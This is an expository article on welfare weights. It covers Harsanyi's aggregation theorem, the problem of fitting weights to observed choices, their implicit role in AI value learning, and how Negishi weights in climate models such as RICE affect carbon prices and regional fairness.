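# Welfare weights fitted to revealed preferences in AI value learning

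## What a welfare weight is and how one is fitted to choices

A welfare weight is the number a decision-maker multiplies one person's interests by when adding up the interests of many. Economists use these weights to compare tax schedules, public projects and climate policies, which help some people and leave others worse off. Designers of AI systems also use weights, explicitly or implicitly, whenever one system serves many users who want different things.

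A planner can choose welfare weights on principle, for instance by counting everyone equally. An analyst can instead fit them to data by looking at what a market, a government or a crowd of users did and working out which weights would make that behaviour optimal. If the data come from an unequal society, fitting may carry that inequality into the objective, even though the analyst seems to impose no ethics of her own.

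### Weight per unit of utility and weight per dollar

Utility is a number that represents how well off a person is under some outcome, or how strongly she prefers it (these are different things, and the difference matters later). A social welfare function turns the utilities of all the people affected into one number by which a planner ranks outcomes. The commonest form is a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

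where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is her Pareto weight. Other forms exist: Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together, and max-min welfare ranks outcomes by the lowest one.

The economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem underlies most defences of the weighted sum, traced the general idea to Abram Bergson. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, described Bergson's version as one where each person freely chooses the form of the function according to her own ethical or political values. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, apply the same idea to learning algorithms. Their planner chooses the weights, and they point out that equal weights are a value judgement too. A classifier trained for accuracy already maximises a welfare function, whether or not anyone intended it to. In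 that function, a person's utility is 1 when the prediction about her is right and 0 when it is wrong, and everybody's weight is 1.

A Pareto weight applies to units of utility. Policies mostly distribute money or things that cost money, so economists also use the marginal welfare weight, which is the social value of one extra dollar to a person. It equals wᵢuᵢ′(cᵢ), where wᵢ is the person's Pareto weight and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is her marginal utility, the extra utility she gets from one more dollar when she already consumes cᵢ. Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls as income rises.

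The two weights can favour different people. Suppose a rich person consumes 100,000 dollars a year, a poor person consumes 10,000, and utility is the logarithm of consumption c, so marginal utility is 1/c. An extra dollar then adds 0.00001 to the rich person's utility and 0.0001 to the poor person's. If a planner gives the rich person a Pareto weight of 4 and the poor person a weight of 1, the rich person counts four times as much per unit of utility. But an extra dollar adds 0.00004 to the planner's measure of welfare if it goes to the rich person and 0.0001 if it goes to the poor person, so the poor person counts two and a half times as much per dollar. The rich person would count more per dollar only with a Pareto weight above 10. Anyone who reports that a policy "favours the poor" or "favours the rich" therefore has to say which weight they mean.

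### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is the best-known justification for adding utilities. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states the theorem for a fixed, finite population, using three assumptions about lotteries, which are choices whose outcomes have known probabilities.

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so it can be represented by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
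- The overall, social ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the social ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive this in a few steps in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The steps below use cash grants in place of their example.

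Ann and Bob can each receive no grant, a partial grant or a full grant. Each person's utility is 0 for no grant and 1 for a full grant. Ann is indifferent between a partial grant for certain and an 80% chance of a full one, so the partial grant's utility to her is 0.8. Its utility to Bob is 0.5. Social utility is 0 when neither gets a grant and 1 when both get full grants.

In the first of two coin tosses, heads gives both people partial grants and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Ann a partial grant and tails gives only Bob one. Each person has a half chance of a partial grant under either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The social value of two partial grants must therefore equal the value of Ann's alone plus the value of Bob's alone. When Bob gets nothing, the social ranking of Ann's prospects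 must match her own, so her partial grant is worth 0.8 of her full grant. By the same reasoning, Bob's is worth 0.5 of his. If w_A is the social value of a full grant to Ann alone and w_B is the social value of one to Bob alone, two partial grants are worth 0.8w_A + 0.5w_B.

That is the weighted sum. The derivation took w_A, the social value of a full grant to Ann while Bob goes without, as an input. The axioms require only that both weights be positive and, on this scale, add up to 1, so they allow weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

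An egalitarian will also object to the assumptions. The first coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal in what they receive and the second never does, yet the Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent between the two tosses. Greaves lists other doubts. The expected-utility axioms may apply to a person's choices but not to an impartial ranking, and a Pareto condition applied before the draw defers to people's beliefs about the odds as well as to their tastes. On the second point, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which restates the theorem for learning agents, notes that it fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. Harsanyi's original proof also contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace it to an unstated assumption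 that one can freely recombine different people's outcomes. Later proofs do without that assumption, so the theorem still holds.

### The scale problem

The theorem cannot determine the weights. A person's choices between lotteries determine her utility only up to an arbitrary zero point and unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying uᵢ by any positive number k and dividing wᵢ by k leaves their product unchanged, so no ranking changes. If an analyst measures Bob's utility from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, his Pareto weight drops from 1 to 0.01, but his treatment stays the same.

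Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to build the weights into the utility scales, so the formula looks like an unweighted sum. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most weighted utilitarianism. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise finds that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers already means something.

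A marginal welfare weight doesn't depend on the scale of a person's utility, because the k cancels in (wᵢ/k) × (kuᵢ′) = wᵢuᵢ′. Since dollars are a shared unit, data on how a planner trades one person's dollars against another's can in principle determine marginal welfare weights up to a common factor, whereas Pareto weights always require a further assumption about scale.

Making that assumption means comparing one person's gains with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains why some such comparison is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved that when a planner has only people's rankings and cannot compare welfare between people, no rule for combining the rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In Harsanyi's result, the comparisons enter through the weights. The kind of comparison needed depends on the welfare function. A sum requires comparable differences in welfare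 (is this gain to Ann larger than that loss to Bob?), as Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), while max-min requires comparable levels (who is worse off?).

Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, can usually judge which friend would enjoy it most. He proposed estimating a person's welfare from their psychological traits and resources, using the same function for everyone, so that only the inputs differ between people. He conceded that nobody knows this function well and that the errors will be significant, especially for people from a very different cultural and social background. This is a problem for a planner whose decisions mostly affect strangers.

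Others set the scale by rule. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to the same range from worst to best, so a person with little at stake gets as long a scale as a person with a great deal. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes the non-uniqueness of Harsanyi's weights to the choice of a common unit. If the unit is a shift in the probabilities of outcomes that everyone welcomes, each person's weight is the inverse of the utility she gains from that shift, and a different shift gives different weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) claims to derive unique ones from people's preferences over lotteries alone. All these results depend on the method for setting the scale, so anyone who doubts the method can doubt the weights.

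### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices among lotteries, so they describe what risks a person would take. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities need not also measure how well her life goes. Their objection would stand even if the weights were settled.

Suppose well-being is a quantity in its own right and a person's lottery utility is its square root. Compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. His theorem would then be true, but utilitarianism would be false and the correct view would be prioritarianism, on which gains to the worse off matter more. Sen, quoted in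 Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that social welfare could be the sum of.

Harsanyi's reply, which Greaves reproduces, was impatient. He said that if people and planners should maximise a weighted sum of lottery utilities anyway, then refusing to call these utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but had good reason to. On her account, words like "well-being" never picked out one exact quantity before decision theory. Similarly, we can't say whether one box is twice the size of another until we know whether size means volume or the length of a side. Harsanyi was therefore entitled, in her view, to choose the lottery measure.

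Another reply adds Bernoulli's hypothesis as a premise. This hypothesis, which John Broome discusses at length, ranks a person's prospects by their expected well-being, which makes utility a linear function of well-being. It also has an implication that is hard to accept: an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it would be exactly as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support the hypothesis indirectly, arguing that impartiality requires the same attitude to risk for everyone and that neutrality is the least arbitrary choice. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not accept their proposal as an answer.

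Fleurbaey and Mongin try to give Sen the independent concept he asked for. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by the classical sum, as Bentham would have, and ask what follows when lotteries are included. Mongin (1994) had earlier restated the theorem to cover many possible sets of individual utilities at once, and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections.

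Greaves may well be right about the word "utilitarianism", but the problem remains for anyone who fits weights to data, because the Pareto weights depend on how utility is measured. Suppose a government treats a dollar to the poor person above as worth 2.5 dollars to the rich one. If marginal utility is the same at every income, the rich person's Pareto weight is 0.4 times the poor person's. If marginal utility is 1/c, it is 4 times, and if marginal utility is 1/c², it is 40 times. The analyst can therefore describe the same government as biased towards the poor or heavily biased towards the rich, depending on a utility curve that the policy does not reveal.

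### Working backwards from an outcome

A planner ordinarily uses given weights to find the best outcome. The inverse problem is to find weights under which an observed outcome would have been the best one available. *Pareto Optimality and Planner’s Problem* (2018), a University of Pittsburgh lecture, states the task as "find the λs that work", where λ stands for the weights.

In the simplest case, a planner divides a fixed sum of money and can move it freely. At the best division no transfer of a dollar can raise W, so the marginal welfare weight wᵢuᵢ′(cᵢ) must be the same for everyone. The same condition lets us infer Pareto weights from incomes, if we assume the incomes are optimal. With logarithmic utility, the weights must be proportional to incomes, so the person with 100,000 dollars must have ten times the Pareto weight of the person with 10,000. Some climate models use this condition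 to set regional weights, which economists call Negishi weights. The condition changes when the planner cannot move money freely, for instance because taxes discourage work. The weights inferred from a tax schedule under this changed condition are called inverse-optimum weights.

Some set of weights almost always fits an outcome that is efficient, or Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If we plot Ann's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the attainable pairs fill a region, and the efficient outcomes lie on its outer edge, the frontier. We assume that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two attainable points stays inside it. This is a mild assumption if lotteries are available, since a coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities from the two.

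Let v be any efficient point. The points at least as good as v for both people form a quadrant stretching up and to the right. This quadrant shares only v with the attainable region, because any other shared point would be an improvement that hurts nobody. Both sets are convex, so by a theorem of Hermann Minkowski a straight line can pass between them. (With more than two people the line becomes a hyperplane, hence "supporting hyperplane".) The line has the form λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ = constant, where the weighted sum is at least the constant throughout the quadrant and at most the constant throughout the attainable region. Neither λ can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit in each person's direction and a negative λ would eventually bring the sum below the constant. Since v lies on the line, no attainable point has a higher sum than v when the λs are used as weights.

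For example, let the frontier be the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1. The point (0.6, 0.8) is optimal for weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the much more unequal point (0.96, 0.28) is optimal for weights of 0.96 and 0.28. Each point on this curve has its own weights, and the larger weight always goes to the person who has the higher utility.

A successful fit is therefore no evidence that an outcome is just. If one person owns everything in an economy and would be worse off if he lost any of it, the outcome is efficient, and it maximises W with a weight of 1 on the owner and 0 on everyone else. An equal division would also maximise W with different weights.

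Sometimes a fit does not even show that the chosen outcome is efficient. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe a region of possible utilities with a vertical edge. With weights of 1 and 0, which count only the first person, every point on that edge is a maximum. At every point except the top one, however, the second person could gain without making the first worse off. Requiring strictly positive weights makes every maximum efficient but excludes some efficient points. Che and colleagues solve this problem by maximising in rounds. The first round allows zero weights for some people, each later round chooses among the remaining ties with new weights, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. The published version, Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, obtains the same set of outcomes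 with weights that can be infinitely small without being zero.

Che and colleagues also suggest that their weights in a sense "reveal" the social planner's preferences. That fits a finance ministry better than a market, because where nobody decided on the distribution, the weights describe the outcome without reflecting anyone's judgement about it.

Fitting fails if the chosen outcome is inefficient, because no strictly positive weights make such an outcome optimal. It can also fail for an efficient outcome if the region is not convex. Where the frontier has a corner, many sets of weights fit equally well. Fitting one set of weights to many decisions is a more useful test. An official who favours poor households in one programme and slights them in the next, for the same stakes, has no consistent weights, so the analyst must settle for weights that make the decisions as nearly optimal as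 possible. A good fit across many decisions shows that the official is consistent, but a consistently prejudiced official would fit just as well. In the version of Harsanyi's formula for learning agents, the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. Weights that an analyst has to recompute each time incomes change do not meet this condition.

### Value learning and its data

In AI research, value learning means inferring an objective from people's behaviour or feedback instead of having a programmer write it. Typically a developer collects choices, assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, finds the function that makes the recorded choices most probable, and trains a system to maximise it. Language-model developers do this with a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. When the choices come from many people rather than one,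 the learned function depends not only on what they want but also on who took part, how many choices each person contributed and how the developer scaled them. It therefore contains something like welfare weights even if nobody chose any. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems match human preferences, maximises a single reward and does not explicitly design for welfare.

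The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have on fuller reflection. It concludes that designers should drop any extra term for equality that conflicts with the theorem's axioms. Even if one accepts the axioms, the weights and the utility scales are still open, and most disputes about distribution can be restated as disputes about those.

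A fitted welfare weight depends on whose choices the data record. Market outcomes, such as the regional incomes behind some climate models, result from many transactions, not from anyone's decision about who should have what. Cost-benefit analysts use individuals' own choices, which are evidence of how much a dollar matters to a person at different incomes. Official decisions, such as tax schedules or the ranking of households in Mexico's cash-transfer programme PROGRESA, reflect both a government's values and its political constraints. Stakeholder judgements, used for transplant allocation, come from people asked directly who should have priority. Annotators judge which of two model outputs is better, often on behalf of strangers. Spending on AI services depends on willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for a benefit, which rises with income as well as need.

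## Climate models with weights fitted to current regional incomes

Integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. Economists use them to estimate how fast the world should cut emissions and what carbon price (a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) would achieve that. In these models, production causes emissions, emissions raise temperatures, and higher temperatures reduce later production. Abatement, meaning spending to lower emissions, reduces consumption today but protects it later.

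Builders of climate models that divide the world into regions must decide how to add up gains and losses in rich and poor places. Many use Negishi weights, which they calculate from each region's consumption, so that richer regions get larger weights. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, names RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as popular models that use these weights. The method comes from a theorem about markets that Takashi Negishi published in 1960.

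### Negishi's theorem

In a competitive equilibrium, each person buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford, and prices settle where total purchases match total supplies. Nobody maximises anything on behalf of the group. Negishi proved that one can still find the equilibrium by maximising a sum of utilities with the right weights. Each person's weight must be the inverse of her marginal utility of income at the equilibrium, as Stanton explains in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2010).

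If person i spends her income in the way that maximizes her utility, her last dollar adds the same utility whichever good she spends it on. That amount is her marginal utility of income, μᵢ, so one more unit of a good with price p adds μᵢp to her utility.

Now take a planner who divides the same supplies so as to maximise w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. At the best division, moving a unit of a good from one person to another gains nothing, so one more unit must add the same amount to the weighted sum whoever receives it. At the market outcome that amount is wᵢμᵢp. If wᵢ = 1/μᵢ, it equals p for everyone, and this holds for every good. The market outcome therefore meets the planner's conditions, and because marginal utility falls, those conditions pick out a maximum. With a single consumption good that costs one dollar, μᵢ is just uᵢ′(cᵢ), which gives

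wᵢ = 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

The difficulty is that the right weights depend on an equilibrium that the analyst has not found yet. Negishi's procedure gets round this by trial and error:

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Solve the planner's problem and check how far each person's consumption is from what her budget allows.
3. Raise the weights of people who are under budget and lower the weights of those who are over it.
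4. Repeat until everyone is on budget.

Suppose a rich person has an income of 80, a poor person has 20, and both have logarithmic utility. The planner then divides the total of 100 in proportion to the weights. Equal weights give each person 50, which is 30 less than the rich person's income and 30 more than the poor person's. If the analyst closes half of the gap at each step, the rich person's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.725, and approaches 0.8. The formula gives the same answer directly, since logarithmic utility makes the weights proportional to incomes, or 0.8 and 0.2 if they sum to 1.

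The table shows how four changes alter the weighted sum, first with the fitted weights and then with a weight of 1 on each utility.

| Change from incomes of 80 and 20 | Fitted weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Each utility weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person gives 5 to the poor person | −0.007 | +0.159 |
| Poor person gives 5 to the rich person | −0.009 | −0.227 |
| Rich person loses 5, poor person gains 4 | −0.015 | +0.118 |
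| Rich person gains 5, poor person loses 4 | +0.004 | −0.163 |

A transfer of 5 in either direction lowers the fitted sum. The last two rows are more like climate policies, since abatement that costs one region money can reduce damage in another without a transfer between them. A policy that costs the rich person 5 and benefits the poor person by 4 lowers the fitted sum, while one that benefits the rich person by 5 and costs the poor person 4 raises it.

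Redistributing a fixed total of dollars can't raise the fitted objective. Because marginal utility falls, a person who gains t dollars gains at most uᵢ′(cᵢ)t in utility, and a person who loses t dollars loses at least that much. With weights wᵢ = 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ), a gain of t dollars raises the weighted sum by at most t, and a loss of t dollars lowers it by at least t. The total change in the weighted sum is therefore at most the change in total dollars, which is zero for a redistribution. For small changes, the objective adds up dollars regardless of who gets them.

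The proof doesn't depend on the numbers 80 and 20. If the incomes were 99 and 1, the fitted weights would be 0.99 and 0.01, and again no transfer would count as an improvement. If someone made the transfer of 5 from 80 and 20 anyway, refitting would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the new incomes would count as the best possible ones. The proof therefore shows only that the analyst has chosen weights under which transfers never count as an improvement. It is not evidence that a distribution is good, that transfers would fail to help the poor, or that governments could not make them.

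### How RICE applies the weights

RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the best-known model of this kind. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced it in 1996, and the 2010 version has twelve regions. Each region has one representative consumer, who consumes the regional average, and all the consumers have the same utility curve. In Lang's runs, marginal utility is 1/c^1.5, where c is consumption, so it falls somewhat faster than under logarithmic utility.

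If the objective added up these utilities without weights, the optimum would move resources from rich regions to poor ones through any channel available in the model. Yang and Nordhaus encountered this in a later study of technology transfers. In a passage that Stanton quotes, they complained that capital from the richest region "inundates" the small channels meant for technology, and they concluded that only Negishi weights could give reasonable flows.

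Stanton describes a fitting procedure with two runs. In the first run, the modeller applies no weights and allows no trade or transfers, so each region can use only its own output. The modeller then computes the inverse of each region's marginal utility in each period and enters these numbers as fixed weights in the second run. Lang repeats the step until the weights match the consumption levels they produce.

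Negishi's theorem gives each person a single weight for all time. Nordhaus and Yang called this the "pure Negishi solution" and departed from it because they wanted weighted marginal utility to be equal across regions in every period. Their weights change over time, and a region's weight in period t is vₜ/u′(cᵢₜ), where cᵢₜ is its consumption per person and vₜ is a factor common to all regions. This factor determines how much the model discounts later consumption on the grounds that the world will be richer.

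The weights are thus fitted to the consumption that the model projects for each region on its own, starting from today's economies. Stanton says they "freeze" the current distribution of income. The proof above shows that this is accurate for transfers, but regions in RICE still grow at different speeds, and a region that catches up gets a larger weight later.

Lang reports that Africa's weight in 2025 is roughly 70 times smaller than that of the United States, so a unit of utility counts about 70 times as much for an American as for an African. An extra dollar counts the same for both, because the weights are chosen to make the marginal welfare weight equal everywhere. With RICE's utility curve, a 70-fold gap in weights corresponds to a 17-fold gap in consumption per person. With logarithmic utility, the weights would differ only 17-fold.

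Pareto weights depend on the scale of utility. RICE fixes that scale by giving everyone the same utility curve, and it uses the curve to compare richer people with poorer ones whenever it discounts the future. It is therefore fair to say that the weights make the welfare of the rich count for more within the model.

### The case for the weights

The modellers mainly defend the weights by saying that they are describing markets and make no claim about fairness. Nordhaus wrote in 2013 that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical standing. In a user's manual from the same year, he and Paul Sztorc denied that the solution represents a world planner allocating resources. On this reading, which Lang calls the positive approach, the weighted sum is only a convenient way to compute what competitive markets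 would do if emissions were priced efficiently.

This is a reasonable defence of using the weights in a simulation, but it doesn't justify using them to recommend a policy. Real markets leave most climate damage unpriced, so the "market" solution describes a policy that governments have not yet adopted. Economists usually present the carbon price in that solution as optimal. Anyone who advises a government to charge that price needs an ethical reason for the weights, and the theorem is not one.

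Modellers also want to exclude transfers that they consider politically impossible. Klaus Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, conceded in 2003 that large capital flows to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare. Without the weights, they wrote, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". A climate model whose main result was that world incomes should be equalised would be of little use to climate negotiators.

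But a modeller can forbid transfers without changing the weights. Lang argues that what is feasible belongs in the constraints of the problem, while the welfare function should express what is valuable. The two methods give different answers. Even if transfers are forbidden in the two-person example, a planner must decide whether the rich person should bear a cost of 5 to spare the poor person a loss of 4. The planner would accept this with equal weights but not with the fitted weights, although neither option involves a transfer.

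In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) weight everyone equally. They leave out large transfers as unrealistic, since nobody is negotiating transfers on that scale.

The third attraction of Negishi weights is that they produce one carbon price for the whole world. Let Cᵢ′ be the cost of the last ton that region i abates. A planner should abate in each region until wᵢuᵢ′Cᵢ′ equals the weighted value of the worldwide damage avoided by emitting one ton less. That value is the same wherever the ton comes from. Negishi weights make wᵢuᵢ′ the same in every region too, so Cᵢ′ must also be equal across regions, and the world achieves its total abatement at the lowest monetary cost.

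With equal weights and no transfers, the product of marginal utility and marginal abatement cost, uᵢ′Cᵢ′, must instead be the same in every region. Rich regions, where marginal utility is low, should therefore pay more for their last ton of abatement. The same total abatement then costs more money but reduces welfare less, and Lang calls this "welfare-cost-effective".

With differentiated prices, polluting industries may move to wherever the price is low. Lang mentions border charges and binding emission caps as remedies. He also describes a way to return to a single price: governments could allocate emission permits according to the equal-weights solution and then let regions trade them. Rich regions would buy permits from poor ones until prices converged, and both would gain. Total emissions would stay at the level of the equal-weights solution, so a single price does not require Negishi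 weights.

The efficient amount of abatement depends on who holds the wealth, because people's willingness to pay for abatement varies with their income. This makes it hard to settle that amount first and leave distribution to taxes and transfers, as some economists prefer. The redistribution would also have to be very large. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) splits each RICE region into five income groups and assumes that all groups in a region suffer the same dollar damage. In that model, only a 65% tax on consumption, returned to everyone in the region in equal shares, brings the optimal carbon price back down to the level that RICE gives when it ignores inequality within regions.

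### Stanton's objection

Stanton objects that modellers use diminishing marginal utility where it suits them and cancel it where it does not. Her target is the way the models treat time. Economists commonly discount future consumption at the rate

r = ρ + ηg,

where ρ is pure time preference (the extent to which later welfare counts for less simply because it is later), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast marginal utility falls. The term ηg reflects the idea that a dollar matters less to people who are richer.

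With RICE's η of 1.5, a dollar adds about 2.8 times as much utility for a person who consumes half as much. If people in 2080 are twice as rich as people today, a dollar of damage to them therefore has about a third of the weight of a dollar of abatement cost today, even before pure time preference, which favors abating less. The same η implies that a dollar is worth 2.8 times as much in a region that is half as rich today, but the Negishi weights cancel this difference between regions.

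Combining the two rules can give perverse results. Suppose an African consumes a seventeenth of what an American does, and African consumption grows by 3% a year. After 50 years, the African is still only about a quarter as rich as the American is today. Yet because the world has become richer, a Negishi-weighted model discounts the damage she suffers, and it weighs that damage against costs to an American who was richer all along. According to the model's own utility curve, her dollar should count for more than the American's.

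In 1932 Lionel Robbins urged economists not to compare the welfare of different people, and Stanton traces the profession's caution about redistribution partly to him. A modeller who took his advice would have to give up the term ηg as well as the comparison between regions, because ηg depends on comparing people today with different people in 2080. Stanton accepts that maximising total money in every region and period would at least be consistent.

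She also complains that few users of the models know about the weights. Technical descriptions usually refer to equalising the shadow price of capital, which hides the ethical choice from readers without training in economics. She is not persuaded by appeals to political feasibility, since foreign aid and debt relief already redistribute some income and the same models recommend abatement that current technology can't achieve. Her remedies include full disclosure and publishing results both with and without the weights. However, she assumes that dropping the weights means letting income flow between regions. None of her proposals combines equal weights with a separate ban on transfers, which turned out to be the more informative comparison.

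### Distorted saving

RICE's weights also cause a technical problem, even if one accepts their ethics. Francis Dennig and Johannes Emmerling showed in 2019, and again with David Anthoff in 2021, that weights that change over time distort saving, a result Lang summarises.

A weight affects a region's choice between consuming now and saving for later only if it changes over time, because a constant weight multiplies the region's utility by the same number at every date. RICE's weight is the inverse of marginal utility, so it grows fastest in the regions where consumption grows fastest, which inflates those regions' future utility relative to their present utility.

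Suppose one region grows by 4% a year and another by 1%. With η at 1.5, diminishing marginal utility should lead people in the fast-growing region to discount future consumption by 6% a year, and people in the slow-growing region by 1.5%. The weights replace both rates with a single world rate between them. The fast-growing region then saves more than its people's preferences imply, and the slow-growing region saves less.

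This weakens the defence that the model only simulates markets. Negishi's theorem is about constant weights, and Anthoff and his co-authors found that time-varying weights don't yield a Pareto-efficient outcome. Constant weights would not distort saving, but they would not keep weighted marginal utility equal across regions in every period. Nordhaus and Yang used that equality to rule out transfers and secure a single carbon price throughout.

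### Equal weights without transfers

Lang's study measures how much the weights matter for policy. He posted it in December 2025, and his January 2026 revision has the same main results. He adapted the 2010 version of RICE so that he could change the weights while keeping the ban on transfers between regions, then solved it in three ways. One solution uses Negishi weights. The other two give equal weight to every person's utility, but one requires the same carbon price everywhere and the other lets it differ by region. Damages, abatement costs, the utility curve and the rate of pure time preference (1.5% a year) are the same in all three.

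| Solution in Lang's simulations | Carbon price in 2025, dollars per ton | Peak warming | Total industrial emissions, billion tons of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 3.00°C | 3,815 |
| Equal weights, one price | 29 | 2.93°C | 3,629 |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 5 (Africa) to 338 (United States) | 2.60°C | 3,032 |

Equal weights raise the uniform price by about 15% and lower total emissions by about 5%. When prices can differ by region, total emissions fall by 21%. The European Union would pay $199 a ton, China $32 and India $10. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions but fall by much more elsewhere.

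The American price in the last row is about 70 times the African price. The two regions' Negishi weights have the same ratio because both ratios compare the regions' marginal utilities. The gap in marginal utility increases the rich region's influence under Negishi weights and its share of the cost under equal weights.

Poor regions are better off under regional prices than in the Negishi solution. Rich regions lose over the period as a whole, although every region consumes more after 2150 because climate damage is lower. Lang finds that the changes in consumption per person are small compared with the existing inequality between regions.

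The choice of discount rate still matters more than the choice of regional weights. When Lang lowers pure time preference from 1.5% to 0.1%, the value used in the Stern Review for the British government, the Negishi-weighted price rises fourfold, from 25 to 100 dollars. Equal weights raise the uniform price by 15% at the higher rate and 21% at the lower one. At the lower rate, regional prices cut emissions by 27%.

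Lang holds saving rates fixed, so his figures leave out the saving distortion. Changing the weights also changes the discounting, because the Negishi solution applies one growth-related discount factor to the whole world, while under equal weights each region's own growth determines its factor. The 15% therefore reflects this change in discounting as well as the greater weight given to poor regions in a given year.

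A second model supports the larger result, that regional prices with equal weights mean less warming. Budolfson and colleagues compared regional prices with a uniform price in RICE and in a separate model, FUND, using equal weights in both cases. Peak temperature was lower with regional prices. In RICE, the future emissions of rich regions almost disappeared, while Africa could go on emitting into the twenty-second century. FUND showed the same pattern, but the amounts differed.

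### When equal weights raise the price

Lang shows that whether giving the poor more weight leads to stricter climate policy depends on who gains from a higher carbon price. He uses a simplified world with a rich North and a poor South that must share one carbon price.

At the Negishi price, a small price increase brings equal total benefits and costs in dollars. Suppose the increase avoids $6 of damage in the South and $4 in the North, and raises abatement costs by $4 in the South and $6 in the North. The South gains $2 and the North loses $2. With equal weights, the South's gain counts for more than the North's loss, so the price should rise. If the South instead lost $2 and the North gained $2, the price should fall.

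The general condition is that equal weights raise the uniform price if and only if

D_S′/D_N′ > C_N″/C_S″.

On the left, D_S′ and D_N′ are the damage that one more ton of abatement avoids in the South and in the North. On the right, C″ is the slope of a region's marginal abatement cost curve. A region with a steep curve responds to a higher price with little extra abatement, so it bears little of the extra cost. The ratio C_N″/C_S″ is therefore the South's extra cost relative to the North's. The condition holds when the South's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the costs.

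In Lang's illustrative figures, the South has 3.7 times the North's population, and the North has 3.2 times the South's income per person. If damages are twice as large a share of income in the South as in the North, and abatement costs are otherwise alike, equal weights raise the price by 22%. If the share is half as large in the South, they lower it by 23%.

Population growth also matters because abatement comes before most of the damage. Suppose that damages take the same share of income in both places, but the South's population grows by 2% a year for 50 years while the North's stays constant. Equal weights then raise the price by 29%, because more people in the South will suffer the damage. Faster income growth in the South generally has the opposite effect.

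Lang also restates the condition in terms of regional preferences: equal weights raise the price exactly when the South prefers a higher worldwide price than the North does. Under some further assumptions, including constant marginal damages, the Negishi price is an average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by wealth. The equal-weights price is roughly an average weighted by population. Lang compares the two with "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote". Alan Manne, one of the builders of MERGE, had already described Negishi weights in 1999 as each region's "dollar voting rights" over the world's resources.

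### Africa's part in the result

In RICE, the higher uniform price is almost entirely due to Africa, which has the highest marginal damages relative to the size of its economy and the fastest population growth. Its abatement cost curve is also fairly steep, so a higher price costs it comparatively little. Its preferred worldwide price in 2025 is $64 a ton, against $30 for the United States, $13 for China and $7 for Russia. Preferred prices don't divide neatly between rich and poor regions, since the European Union would choose $63. But Africa has both the strongest interest in a high price and the smallest Negishi weight.

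Lang confirmed this with two further runs. In one, he gave Africans a weight of zero and kept everyone else's weights equal. The carbon price path became nearly identical to the Negishi one, and peak warming returned to 3.00°C. Fitting weights to regional incomes therefore has almost the same effect on the level of a uniform carbon price as leaving Africans out and counting everyone else equally.

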